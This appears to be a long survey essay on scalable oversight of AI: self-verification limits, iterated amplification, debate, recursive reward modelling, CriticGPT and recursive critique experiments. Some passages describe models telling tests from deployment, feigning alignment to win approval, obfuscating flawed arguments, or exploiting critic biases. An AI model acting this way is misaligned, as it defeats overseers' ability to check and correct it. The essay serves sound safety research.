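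An endless list of this kind is not possible for more complicated goals, such as 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true arithmetical statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a computer can check the part after "such that". No computer can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. The same is true of full soundness, which is a stronger requirement. The endless lists that do exist also have drawbacks for a designer. The standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove that every theory in such a list proves the required property of the next, and the known constructions generally depend on self-reference or other artificial tricks.

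### Can a tower of supervisors guarantee safety?

A more recent argument applies Rice's theorem directly to AI oversight. According to the theorem, if some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a tower in which M₀ is the AI system and each Mₙ₊₁ has to verify that Mₙ is safe. If a supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it can inspect only part of the system's behaviour, and some change could make the system unsafe outside that part. If the supervisor is powerful enough to avoid this, it is a general, self-modifying system too, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next modification will keep it safe. Another supervisor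 would have the same problem, so no finite tower can certify that M₀ will stay safe, and neither can an infinite one. The paper applies this conclusion to debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

The definition of strict levels already implies that the highest supervisor has no certificate. The argument adds that nobody could ever supply one, which goes too far. The theorem is about the set of all possible programs, while a developer needs to know about one supervisor. An undecidable question has infinitely many instances, and many of them can be easy. For example, it may be simple to prove that a particular supervisor rejects every proposed change to itself.

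Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this, agreeing that exhaustive search can in principle certify any fixed, finite system and that whether a deployed system actually fails is an empirical question. The paper replies that a certificate for today's version doesn't carry over to tomorrow's. But a developer might prove that a particular update procedure preserves safety. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a procedure that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a developer can escape the theorem by restricting the permitted updates, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't determine how much it would lose, which is an engineering question.

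The case against weaker supervisors also depends on the strong assumption that they judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker can be far simpler than the system it checks, because it examines an argument that covers all inputs. Rice's theorem rules out a judge that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that approves only what it can prove safe and rejects everything else. Such a judge will reject some safe systems, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, and for a highly capable system it might reject nearly all useful versions. That would be a serious practical problem, but the judge could still guarantee the safety of any system it approved.

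### Statistical assurance

Developers rarely have proofs about their AI systems and mostly rely on tests. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every system in a series can pass all its tests and still be unsafe. Suppose the tests at stage t are the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to t. We can construct a series of systems in which the one at stage t behaves correctly on all those inputs and wrongly on every larger one. Certifying a system at 99.9% confidence, letting it change once and certifying it again would therefore turn an impossibility into what the paper calls "a silent reliability risk".

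The construction is valid, but it works because the designer of the unsafe systems knows the tests in advance. Suppose instead that an evaluator draws the tests at random, after the system is fixed, from the same kinds of input the system will meet in use. If the system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 straight passes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. This guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of input, gives little assurance about very rare disasters, and fails if the system can tell tests from real use.

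The risk of a missed error also accumulates over repeated testing. If each round of certification has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing an unsafe change, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a miss is only about 37%. The developer can slow this accumulation by running more tests per round, so statistical trust doesn't run out after a fixed number of generations, as it does for the tiling agents, but maintaining it requires more testing.

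### Systems built so that they can be verified

Another reply is to build systems that are provably safe instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They argue that developers should combine components already proved safe, using operations that preserve safety. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, and the construction of each system provides its proof.

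Melo and colleagues emphasize systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network that processes a fixed-size input does a fixed amount of computation, so an evaluator could in principle check every input, but in practice there are far too many. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and at 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, that exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI agent runs the network in a loop, so it is not even guaranteed to stop unless the developer adds a safeguard such as a step counter.

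Their more practical suggestion is to filter each output through a judge function J. If J rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default that J accepts. Every released output therefore satisfies J, however complicated the network is. This guarantee holds even if the network keeps changing, as long as updates can't alter the filter.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting attention to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty. Checking one finite system is possible in principle but can take an infeasible amount of computation, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary safety property holds across all possible finite systems. The point about computation is a good one, and Melo and colleagues note that exhaustively verifying one computer takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to verify it. The point about all possible systems matters less,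 because a developer needs a guarantee only for the systems the updates can produce.

The larger weakness of the filter is J. The filter guarantees that outputs satisfy J, but nobody knows how to write a J that captures everything people care about, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. If J is another trained model, the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgement.

### Judges that are merely fallible

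The AI judges now in use are not formal theories, in which a single contradiction would make every statement provable. A language model that contradicts itself about one comment doesn't go on to approve every program. A judge that outputs probabilities can also score a version of the liar paradox consistently. Suppose it assigns probability v to the verdict "this verdict is mistaken" being correct. The verdict is correct exactly when it is mistaken, so v = 1 − v, and v = 0.5. That score is uninformative, which is reasonable for a verdict with no content.

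Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't prevent a judge from knowing its own track record either. If a judge correctly assesses 97% of a set of programs whose faults are already known, it can truthfully report that figure. The figure is a statistical claim based on outside evidence, not a proof that the judge is always right. It can still mislead, because a judge that is accurate overall may be much less accurate about its own work, as GPT-5 was in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues.

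Some difficulties that look like problems of self-reference would remain even if a separate judge did the checking. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, models an AI system that checks whether it has interpreted its own rules consistently. If the rules contain n ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Because the difficulty comes from the number of combinations, a separate judge one level up would find the task just as hard if given the same rules.

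Ranking the levels also doesn't remove errors that the levels share, even in the logicians' hierarchy of theories. T₁ contains all the axioms of T₀, so if one of those axioms is false, T₁ and every theory above it contain the same false axiom and still prove that T₀ is sound. Similarly, ranking a code reviewer above the code writer doesn't help the reviewer catch errors that fall in their shared blind spots.

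## How does iterated amplification keep the overseer ahead of the system it trains?

In the hierarchy of formal theories, an agent can approve only successors with weaker axioms than its own. Iterated amplification aims to make each successor more capable than the last, while keeping its overseer more capable still. The overseer is a person helped by several copies of the current model, who should answer better than one copy would alone.

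### The training loop

Let H be the human and A(n) the model after n rounds of training. Amplify(H, A(n)) is the team made up of H and several copies of A(n). Given a hard question, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets an answer from one of the copies, asks further subquestions, and then answers the original question. Distillation trains a single model to give the team's answer directly, without the intermediate steps. Each round is therefore

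A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))).

Amplification produces better answers but takes more work, and distillation trains a model to produce them with less. A(0) is untrained, so H ignores it in the first round, and A(1) learns to do what H can do unaided.

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, a look-ahead search guided by the network finds better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Iterated amplification has no game rules to determine which answers are good, so the standard comes from how the human chooses subquestions and combines the replies. The human therefore has to stay involved even when the model is better at most individual steps.

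The overseer of A(n+1) is always H working with copies of A(n). A(n+1) doesn't help oversee its own training and joins the overseer only in the next round, when the trainee is A(n+2). The team doesn't have to be much better than its trainee. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next model already has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that people could do in parallel, and they avoid the internal politics of human organizations. The main assumption is that dividing up the work helps at all.

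### One question, three rounds

Suppose a table lists where one shuffle moves the card in each of 64 positions, and H must work out where the card in position 5 ends up after eight shuffles. The card moves to 12, 40, 3, 27, 9, 61, 33 and finally 18. H has time for only two steps per question, and each step is either looking up one shuffle in the table or asking a copy of the model.

| Round | Overseer | H's two steps | What the new model learns |
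|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H alone | Look up 5 → 12, then 12 → 40 | A(1): two shuffles |
| 2 | H and A(1) | Ask for two shuffles from 5 (40), then two from 40 (27) | A(2): four shuffles |
| 3 | H and A(2) | Ask for four shuffles from 5 (27), then four from 27 (18) | A(3): eight shuffles |

H takes six steps, two of them lookups and four of them subquestions. Without distillation, H's two four-shuffle questions would lead to four two-shuffle questions and then eight lookups, for a total of 14 steps. For n rounds, H takes 2n steps with distillation and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 without it, which for 20 rounds is 40 steps versus about two million. Training takes many examples per round rather than one, but the human effort per example stays the same as the questions get harder.

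The 14 steps would take seven people: one at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. A(3) learns to give the answer these seven would reach together. In general, A(n) imitates a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people, as a reader calculated in a comment on Cotra's post. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes similarly described each round as making the tree one layer deeper.

If the tree grows without limit, it becomes an ideal that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answers this person would give with access to the same machine. Nobody could build HCH, but the training is meant to approximate its answers, which are roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

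It is unclear whether we should want HCH's answers. Each person in the tree sees only a small part of the problem, and some work, such as finding a proof, may require one person to hold the whole problem in mind at once. Yudkowsky has argued that if the tree is far more intelligent than any person in it, the extra intelligence must come from how the people interact, and that an interaction that powerful could also produce aims that none of them has.

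### What each round has to preserve

The amplified overseer has to remain better than its trainee, but that isn't enough, because both can become less accurate as questions gain layers. When Christiano and colleagues trained a model on the shuffle task, the team was always more accurate than the model learning from it, but slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one layer simpler, because a correct answer required several correct subanswers. If each lookup had an independent 1% chance of error and every later step were perfect, an eight-shuffle answer would be right about 92% of the time, while an answer that depended on 1,024 lookups would almost never be right. H could reduce such errors by giving the same subquestion to several copies and comparing their answers.

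Even a more capable overseer can misjudge an answer if it can't see how the trainee arrived at it. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. His example is an AI system asked for an original painting. An overseer that is an excellent critic may still not know that the painting closely copies an obscure work. If the system consulted a library of images, the overseer can check which ones it looked at, but there may be no such record if the system memorized the work during training.

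The usual proposal requires the overseer to know everything the trainee knows that is relevant to the answer. The overseer, a team of H and A(n), uses far more computation than the trainee, A(n+1), which should help. But A(n+1) may learn patterns during training that the team can't reconstruct by reasoning step by step.

Distillation must also avoid giving the model new aims. A model could match the team's answers throughout training because it has learned to seek approval, then behave differently once approval no longer depends on those answers. The likelihood of this may depend on whether the model learns by imitation or from rewards. In imitation, the overseer supplies answers to copy and doesn't evaluate anything in the ordinary sense. When the overseer instead rewards the model by scoring its answers, the model has an incentive to find answers that score better than they deserve. Christiano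 and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected many important applications to use rewards. Imitation seems safer, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will act as the team would on questions that differ from its training questions.

Cotra also lists the assumption that at least some human experts are general enough thinkers to solve any problem an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given unlimited time and assistants of similar ability. This is a very strong claim, but for most practical purposes a developer only needs these experts and their assistants to keep up with the models that other training methods produce.

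### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial tasks, including the shuffle problem and finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the human's place as H, and its lookups always returned the correct fact. To call this program less often, they trained a second model, H′, to imitate how it chose subquestions and combined the answers. H′ then coordinated the copies that produced the training data.

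Some of the subquestions were no simpler than the original. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y, the program asked the model that same question. It then got an alternative, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and kept whichever seemed closer to y. So amplification can also work by comparing guesses, without breaking the problem into smaller parts.

The models learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with models that trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program that stood in for H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. Learning to divide a problem therefore took far fewer examples than learning to solve it. The difference may be smaller on realistic tasks, since the divisions in these experiments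 followed short, exact rules. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments couldn't show whether people can divide up messy problems.

Training ran continuously, so the rounds were less separate than the notation suggests. The copies inside the overseer used the model's own weights, averaged over about the last 1,000 batches of training data, which made them a slightly older version of the model being trained. This kept the model from learning directly from its latest answers, but any mistake it had been making for a while would be present in both the model and the overseer.

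OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as "in its very early stages" and promised later experiments with real people.

### Summarizing whole books

The best-known attempt with real people came three years later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book.

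People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model learned from both. To judge a higher-level summary, they read the summaries it was based on instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that without this shortcut, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on more than 15%. These scores overlapped with those for human-written summaries, but the model's average was much lower. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

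Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step. Raters had judged each step only against the text the model received for it, so a faithful summary of mistaken summaries could get a high score. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage could reasonably accept that, and a rater one level up would see only the reported proposal. The person who reads a code reviewer's comments but not the code has the same problem.

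More training at the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and their first combined summary did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification in which a program, rather than a person or model, decides how to divide the task. They skipped the final step of distilling the system into one model that reads and summarizes a whole book, partly because that model would have needed to take in much more text. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the summarizer is now mostly of historical interest, but how its errors built up still matters for tasks too large for any model to take in.

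### When every step looks right

The errors in the book summaries were accidental, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest arguer can create a similar situation on purpose. They tested AI debate, in which two systems defend opposing answers and narrow their dispute to a small claim that a person can judge. People played the debaters and argued about physics questions. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and consider it a limit on both debate and iterated amplification.

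They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with no publicly known factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because (1) it has no prime factor below some number X, and (2) it has none from X upwards. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can point to the mistake. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims into smaller ranges, nearly every range that anyone checks will contain no factor, as the argument claims.

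Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust such arguments. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. In these arguments, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, show how it supports the answer, and repeat. Eventually, either they are defending something true or they have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

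Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds the flaw 2% of the time. An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, a few correct steps, and a disagreement about the rest.

The design of iterated amplification includes no dishonest debater, but H still has to decide whether to trust an answer assembled from many parts. More seriously, A(n+1) may know things that H and A(n) can't establish by any argument they could check. Barnes and Christiano argue that human experts are often in this position, justifiably 90% confident of something but unable to write out a case that a layperson could verify step by step. If A(n+1) has this kind of expertise, the overseer is no longer ahead of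 it in the way the scheme requires.

### Replies from debate theory

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, but the full argument may be far too long to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to prevent obfuscation while checking only a small part of the argument. A prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

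Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, he could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. Alice would have to show that one of these numbers is wrong, which would require knowing something about where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with effort comparable to hers.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If every argument she can find is fragile, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an earlier version's definition of stability, which was wrong. The result reduces the problem but doesn't make fragile arguments checkable.

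*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol and shows how much harder fragile arguments are to check. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from those she counts as supporting it gives Bob at least a 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one. But if Alice asserts that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

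To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Any set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest possible sum, ρ, which computer scientists call the fractional block sensitivity. He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her false subclaims would overturn it, so their total weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the two-thirds example, ρ is 4.

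If ρ is the same at each of d layers, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three layers, this lower bound is 1/64, and about 190 repeats are enough for a 95% chance of catching Alice. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

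There is no saving when a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true. Reversing any one of them overturns it, so every weight must be at least 1, and ρ = q. In the shuffle question, for example, each answer depends on two others across three layers, so ρᵈ = 2³ = 8, the number of lookups in the whole tree. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than ρᵈ if it can only question the human judge and treats the answers as given. Verifying fragile arguments will need another source of evidence, perhaps knowledge of how the judge reaches decisions.

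These proofs are about debate and assume the human's final judgement is correct. H could probably apply their main idea by refusing to rely on answers that one wrong subanswer would overturn. That would make the overseer safer but less capable, since it would give up on questions that the trainee might answer correctly.

### Does anyone use it?

No laboratory appears to train its main models by iterated amplification in its original form, in which a person coordinates copies of each model to produce training data for the next. Anthropic has a closely related plan for recursive oversight, in which assistants trained on one reward signal help build a better one. However, Sam Bowman named debate between AI systems with a human moderator as the main agenda in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on Anthropic's research.

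Part of the reason may be that developers found an easier source of training signals. Li and colleagues say a core driver of recent progress is rewards that a computer can check, such as test cases for code and formal proofs. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks without such checks. Developers also distil models without a human coordinator, as in Self-Verified Distillation.

Using models to help with judging has lasted better. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. This is closer to recursive reward modelling, where earlier models help evaluate an answer rather than write one for the next model to imitate.

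## How does recursive reward modelling split up the work of judging?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people can't evaluate alone, such as writing machine code or introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. The paper describes it as a form of iterated amplification that replaces imitation with reward modelling. The next model produces its own answer instead of copying one, and assistants trained earlier help a person judge how good it is. The model can therefore find solutions that the person and the assistants would not have thought of, as long as they can recognize a good one.

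### Training the assistants first

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. With ordinary reward modelling, people would have to read whole novels to give feedback, which would be slow and expensive. So a second agent summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and describes how the characters develop. These jobs are each easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

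Call the novelist A1 and its reviewer A2. Somebody still has to judge A2's summaries, and if that takes too long, a third agent, A3, can check single sentences of a summary against the chapter they describe. Training starts with the easiest job:

1. A person judges A3's checks without help. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and A3 trains on its scores.
2. The person judges A2's summaries with A3's help, and A2 trains on a reward model of those judgements.
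3. The person judges A1's novels with A2's help, and A1 trains in the same way.

Leike and colleagues number the agents in order of training, so their assistant has the lower number. The numbering here runs upwards from the task, as it does in a ladder of oversight.

Recursive reward modelling divides up only the evaluation. A1 writes the whole novel itself, whereas the person in iterated amplification breaks up the question. This avoids one objection to iterated amplification, that some work requires one mind to hold the whole problem at once. But the evaluation still has to be divisible, and a novel can be dull even if its plot is sound, its prose is clean and its characters are believable.

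The division also has to be complete. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, A1 could do anything with it, including something the reader would hate. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to assess and another point out what the list omits.

A person takes part in the evaluation at every level. The person and A2 together oversee A1, and the person and A3 together oversee A2. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate their staff and the user instructs everyone from the most junior employee to the chief executive. With each new level, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust the assistants with more of the details.

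### Plans, objections and replies

Leike and colleagues explain what the extra levels add by comparing them to formulas in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a plan x and a person either approves it or doesn't. The agent is trying to show that

∃x φ(x),

which means "there is a plan x that passes". Now let A2 raise an objection y before the person decides. The formula becomes

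∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

or "there is a plan x such that, for every objection y, the plan passes". A1 wins if the person still approves x after considering y, and A2 wins if the person rejects it. A2 therefore looks for the most damaging objection it can find.

Suppose x is a program that processes dates, and y is a date on which the program supposedly fails. If there are a million possible dates, a person working alone would have to try them all to be sure the program works. If A2 always finds a failing date when one exists, the person only has to try the date that A2 suggests.

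The person may be unable to tell whether the failure matters, because another part of the software might reject that date before it reaches the program. A3 can then reply to the objection:

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

The plan now passes if every objection y has a reply z that defeats it. A fourth agent could look for faults in the reply, which would add another "for every". Each level adds one alternation between "there is" and "for every", because each agent looks for the best answer to the previous agent.

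In complexity theory, these alternations appear to make problems harder. If the plans are of limited length and a computer can check φ quickly, the problems with a single "there is" form the class NP. One example is whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that each further alternation makes it possible to express problems that the previous level could not. A person who can only check simple claims could therefore, in principle, supervise answers to very hard questions.

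The comparison assumes that every agent plays perfectly. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that A2 will find the one date on which a program fails, and if A2 misses it, the faulty program passes. The outcome also depends on who speaks last. When there are only two agents, A2 speaks last and can get a good plan rejected by raising an objection that the person can't tell is false.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has a similar structure, but its two debaters are copies of one model and rank equally below the judge. Whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, A2 can be rewarded for any help the person finds useful, such as a summary or a test result, including help that supports the plan. The two methods overlap, since Leike and colleagues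 allow the agents to be copies of one model playing against each other.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The scheme depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, defends this with examples from sport, shopping and academic research. Writing a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a combined 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees independently judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept or reject decisions. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of the time.

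Leike also gives counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Code from an untrusted model may be another exception if it is too dangerous to run, because rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it. A yes-or-no answer can also be as hard to check as to produce, though Leike and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation usually helps.

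OpenAI first tested AI assistance for human judges on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model both to summarize a passage and to criticize summaries. Paid labellers then looked for flaws, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques to read. On summaries written by the same model, unaided labellers found something to criticize 54% of the time, and assisted labellers did so 78% of the time.

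To check whether assisted labellers were simply accepting false criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of criticisms to be valid in both conditions, 73% and 71%. So the assistance did help labellers find real flaws, but they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

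A model may also detect a flaw without explaining it, which leaves the person nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the second used its written critiques, with a person deciding how serious they were. The first method produced better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Leike, who worked on the study, later called the gap surprisingly small but found it worrying that it didn't close.

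Two years later, OpenAI moved on to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code, described it, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

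CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

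r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score and n is the number of passages the critique objects to. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, second raters who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's effect on human judgement, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were already more likely to be bad.

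McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with CriticGPT's help writes better code, because that would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs produces better training data, but acknowledged that critics could introduce new, consistent biases. A model could then learn to exploit those biases.

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not run them. OpenAI's current reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, and Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities help it catch more of the serious bugs with fewer false alarms. They also found that, with a small fraction of the computation the code writer had used, the reviewer still caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. This is good evidence that judging can take less computation than doing, even when the same underlying model does both. However, the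 test couldn't measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer had missed.

The advantage was smaller on AI-written code. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computation, its success rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. In everyday use, 46% of its comments on fully AI-written changes led to a correction, compared with 53% for human-written changes. They regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, and differences in the kinds of code could explain the gap. Even a small gap is worth monitoring, though, because AI-written code is what the scheme most needs to judge.

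Skill at writing programs doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems, even when they could solve the problems themselves. To refute a solution, a model has to understand someone else's reasoning and find a case where it fails, which can be harder than writing a correct solution from scratch.

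### Is judging a judgement easier still?

With three or more agents, the person also has to judge the agents that do the judging, and the scheme works only if each of these jobs is easier than the one below. CriticGPT's training gives some reason to doubt that this holds. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, which had no inserted bug to refer to, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those rankings performed much worse. People found it easier to judge a critique when they already knew what was wrong with the code, but in real use they wouldn't know.

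*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether judging gets easier at each level. A critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. A second-order critic does the same after reading two such critiques and the original answers. A third-order critic reads two second-order critiques and everything below them. If judging does get easier, the answers should become more accurate at each level without taking longer.

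In the first experiments, people filled every role. The participants were 32 graduates, and each of the five subjects had 64 multiple-choice questions. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for second-order critiques. In English reading, it rose from 49% to 58% and then 61%. Wen and colleagues added third-order critiques in these two subjects, which raised accuracy to 94% in mathematics and 67% in English. The time per question stayed about the same in mathematics and fell from 18 to 14 minutes in English.

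Higher-order critics draw on more people's work, which could improve accuracy even if judging were no easier. A second-order critique involves five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgement), so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among five independent answers. The vote scored 82% in mathematics, nine points below the second-order critique. They also counted the votes in everything a critic had read. This method scored 88% against third-order critics' 94% in mathematics, so the critics were doing more than following the majority.

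A vote among first-order critiques, again with the same total effort, was a much stronger baseline. It scored 87% in mathematics and almost exactly matched the second-order critics in English and Chinese reading. One question was worth 1.6 percentage points, and in four of the five subjects the second-order critics' advantage was less than two questions. The experiments therefore support first-order critique quite well, but they give only weak evidence that adding a second level works better than collecting more first-order critiques.

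Wen and colleagues then had people judge AI models on harder questions, which the models answered more accurately than the participants did. Two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, supplied all the answers and lower-order critiques, and a person made the final judgement. The table gives the percentage of questions people got right.

| Questions and model | Working alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
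|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the gain came from seeing the model's answers. Judging critiques instead of answers helped in three of the four cases, and moving up another level reduced accuracy in three of the four. The changes after the first step were small, between one and five questions, so exactly where the gain stops is uncertain.

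A person could also do well in this experiment by copying a good model, so it is more useful to compare people's accuracy with that of the outputs they judged. People were more accurate by about five percentage points on average when judging answers or critiques, but by only about two when judging second-order critiques. Wen and colleagues describe people as consistently better than the outputs they judged, although their results include two exceptions. They also report no voting comparison for these experiments, so the gain might come from extra attempts at the question rather than from the successive levels of critique.

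When models filled every role, critiques mostly failed to improve on the first answers. Qwen2.5 14B's results show why: it reached the right answer 56% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, but only 1% of the time when given two wrong answers. The results were about the same at the second and third orders, so the higher critics were mostly repeating what they had read. Wen and colleagues did find some gains on questions they had selected because the first answers were often wrong, but selecting them this way means part of those gains may be luck.

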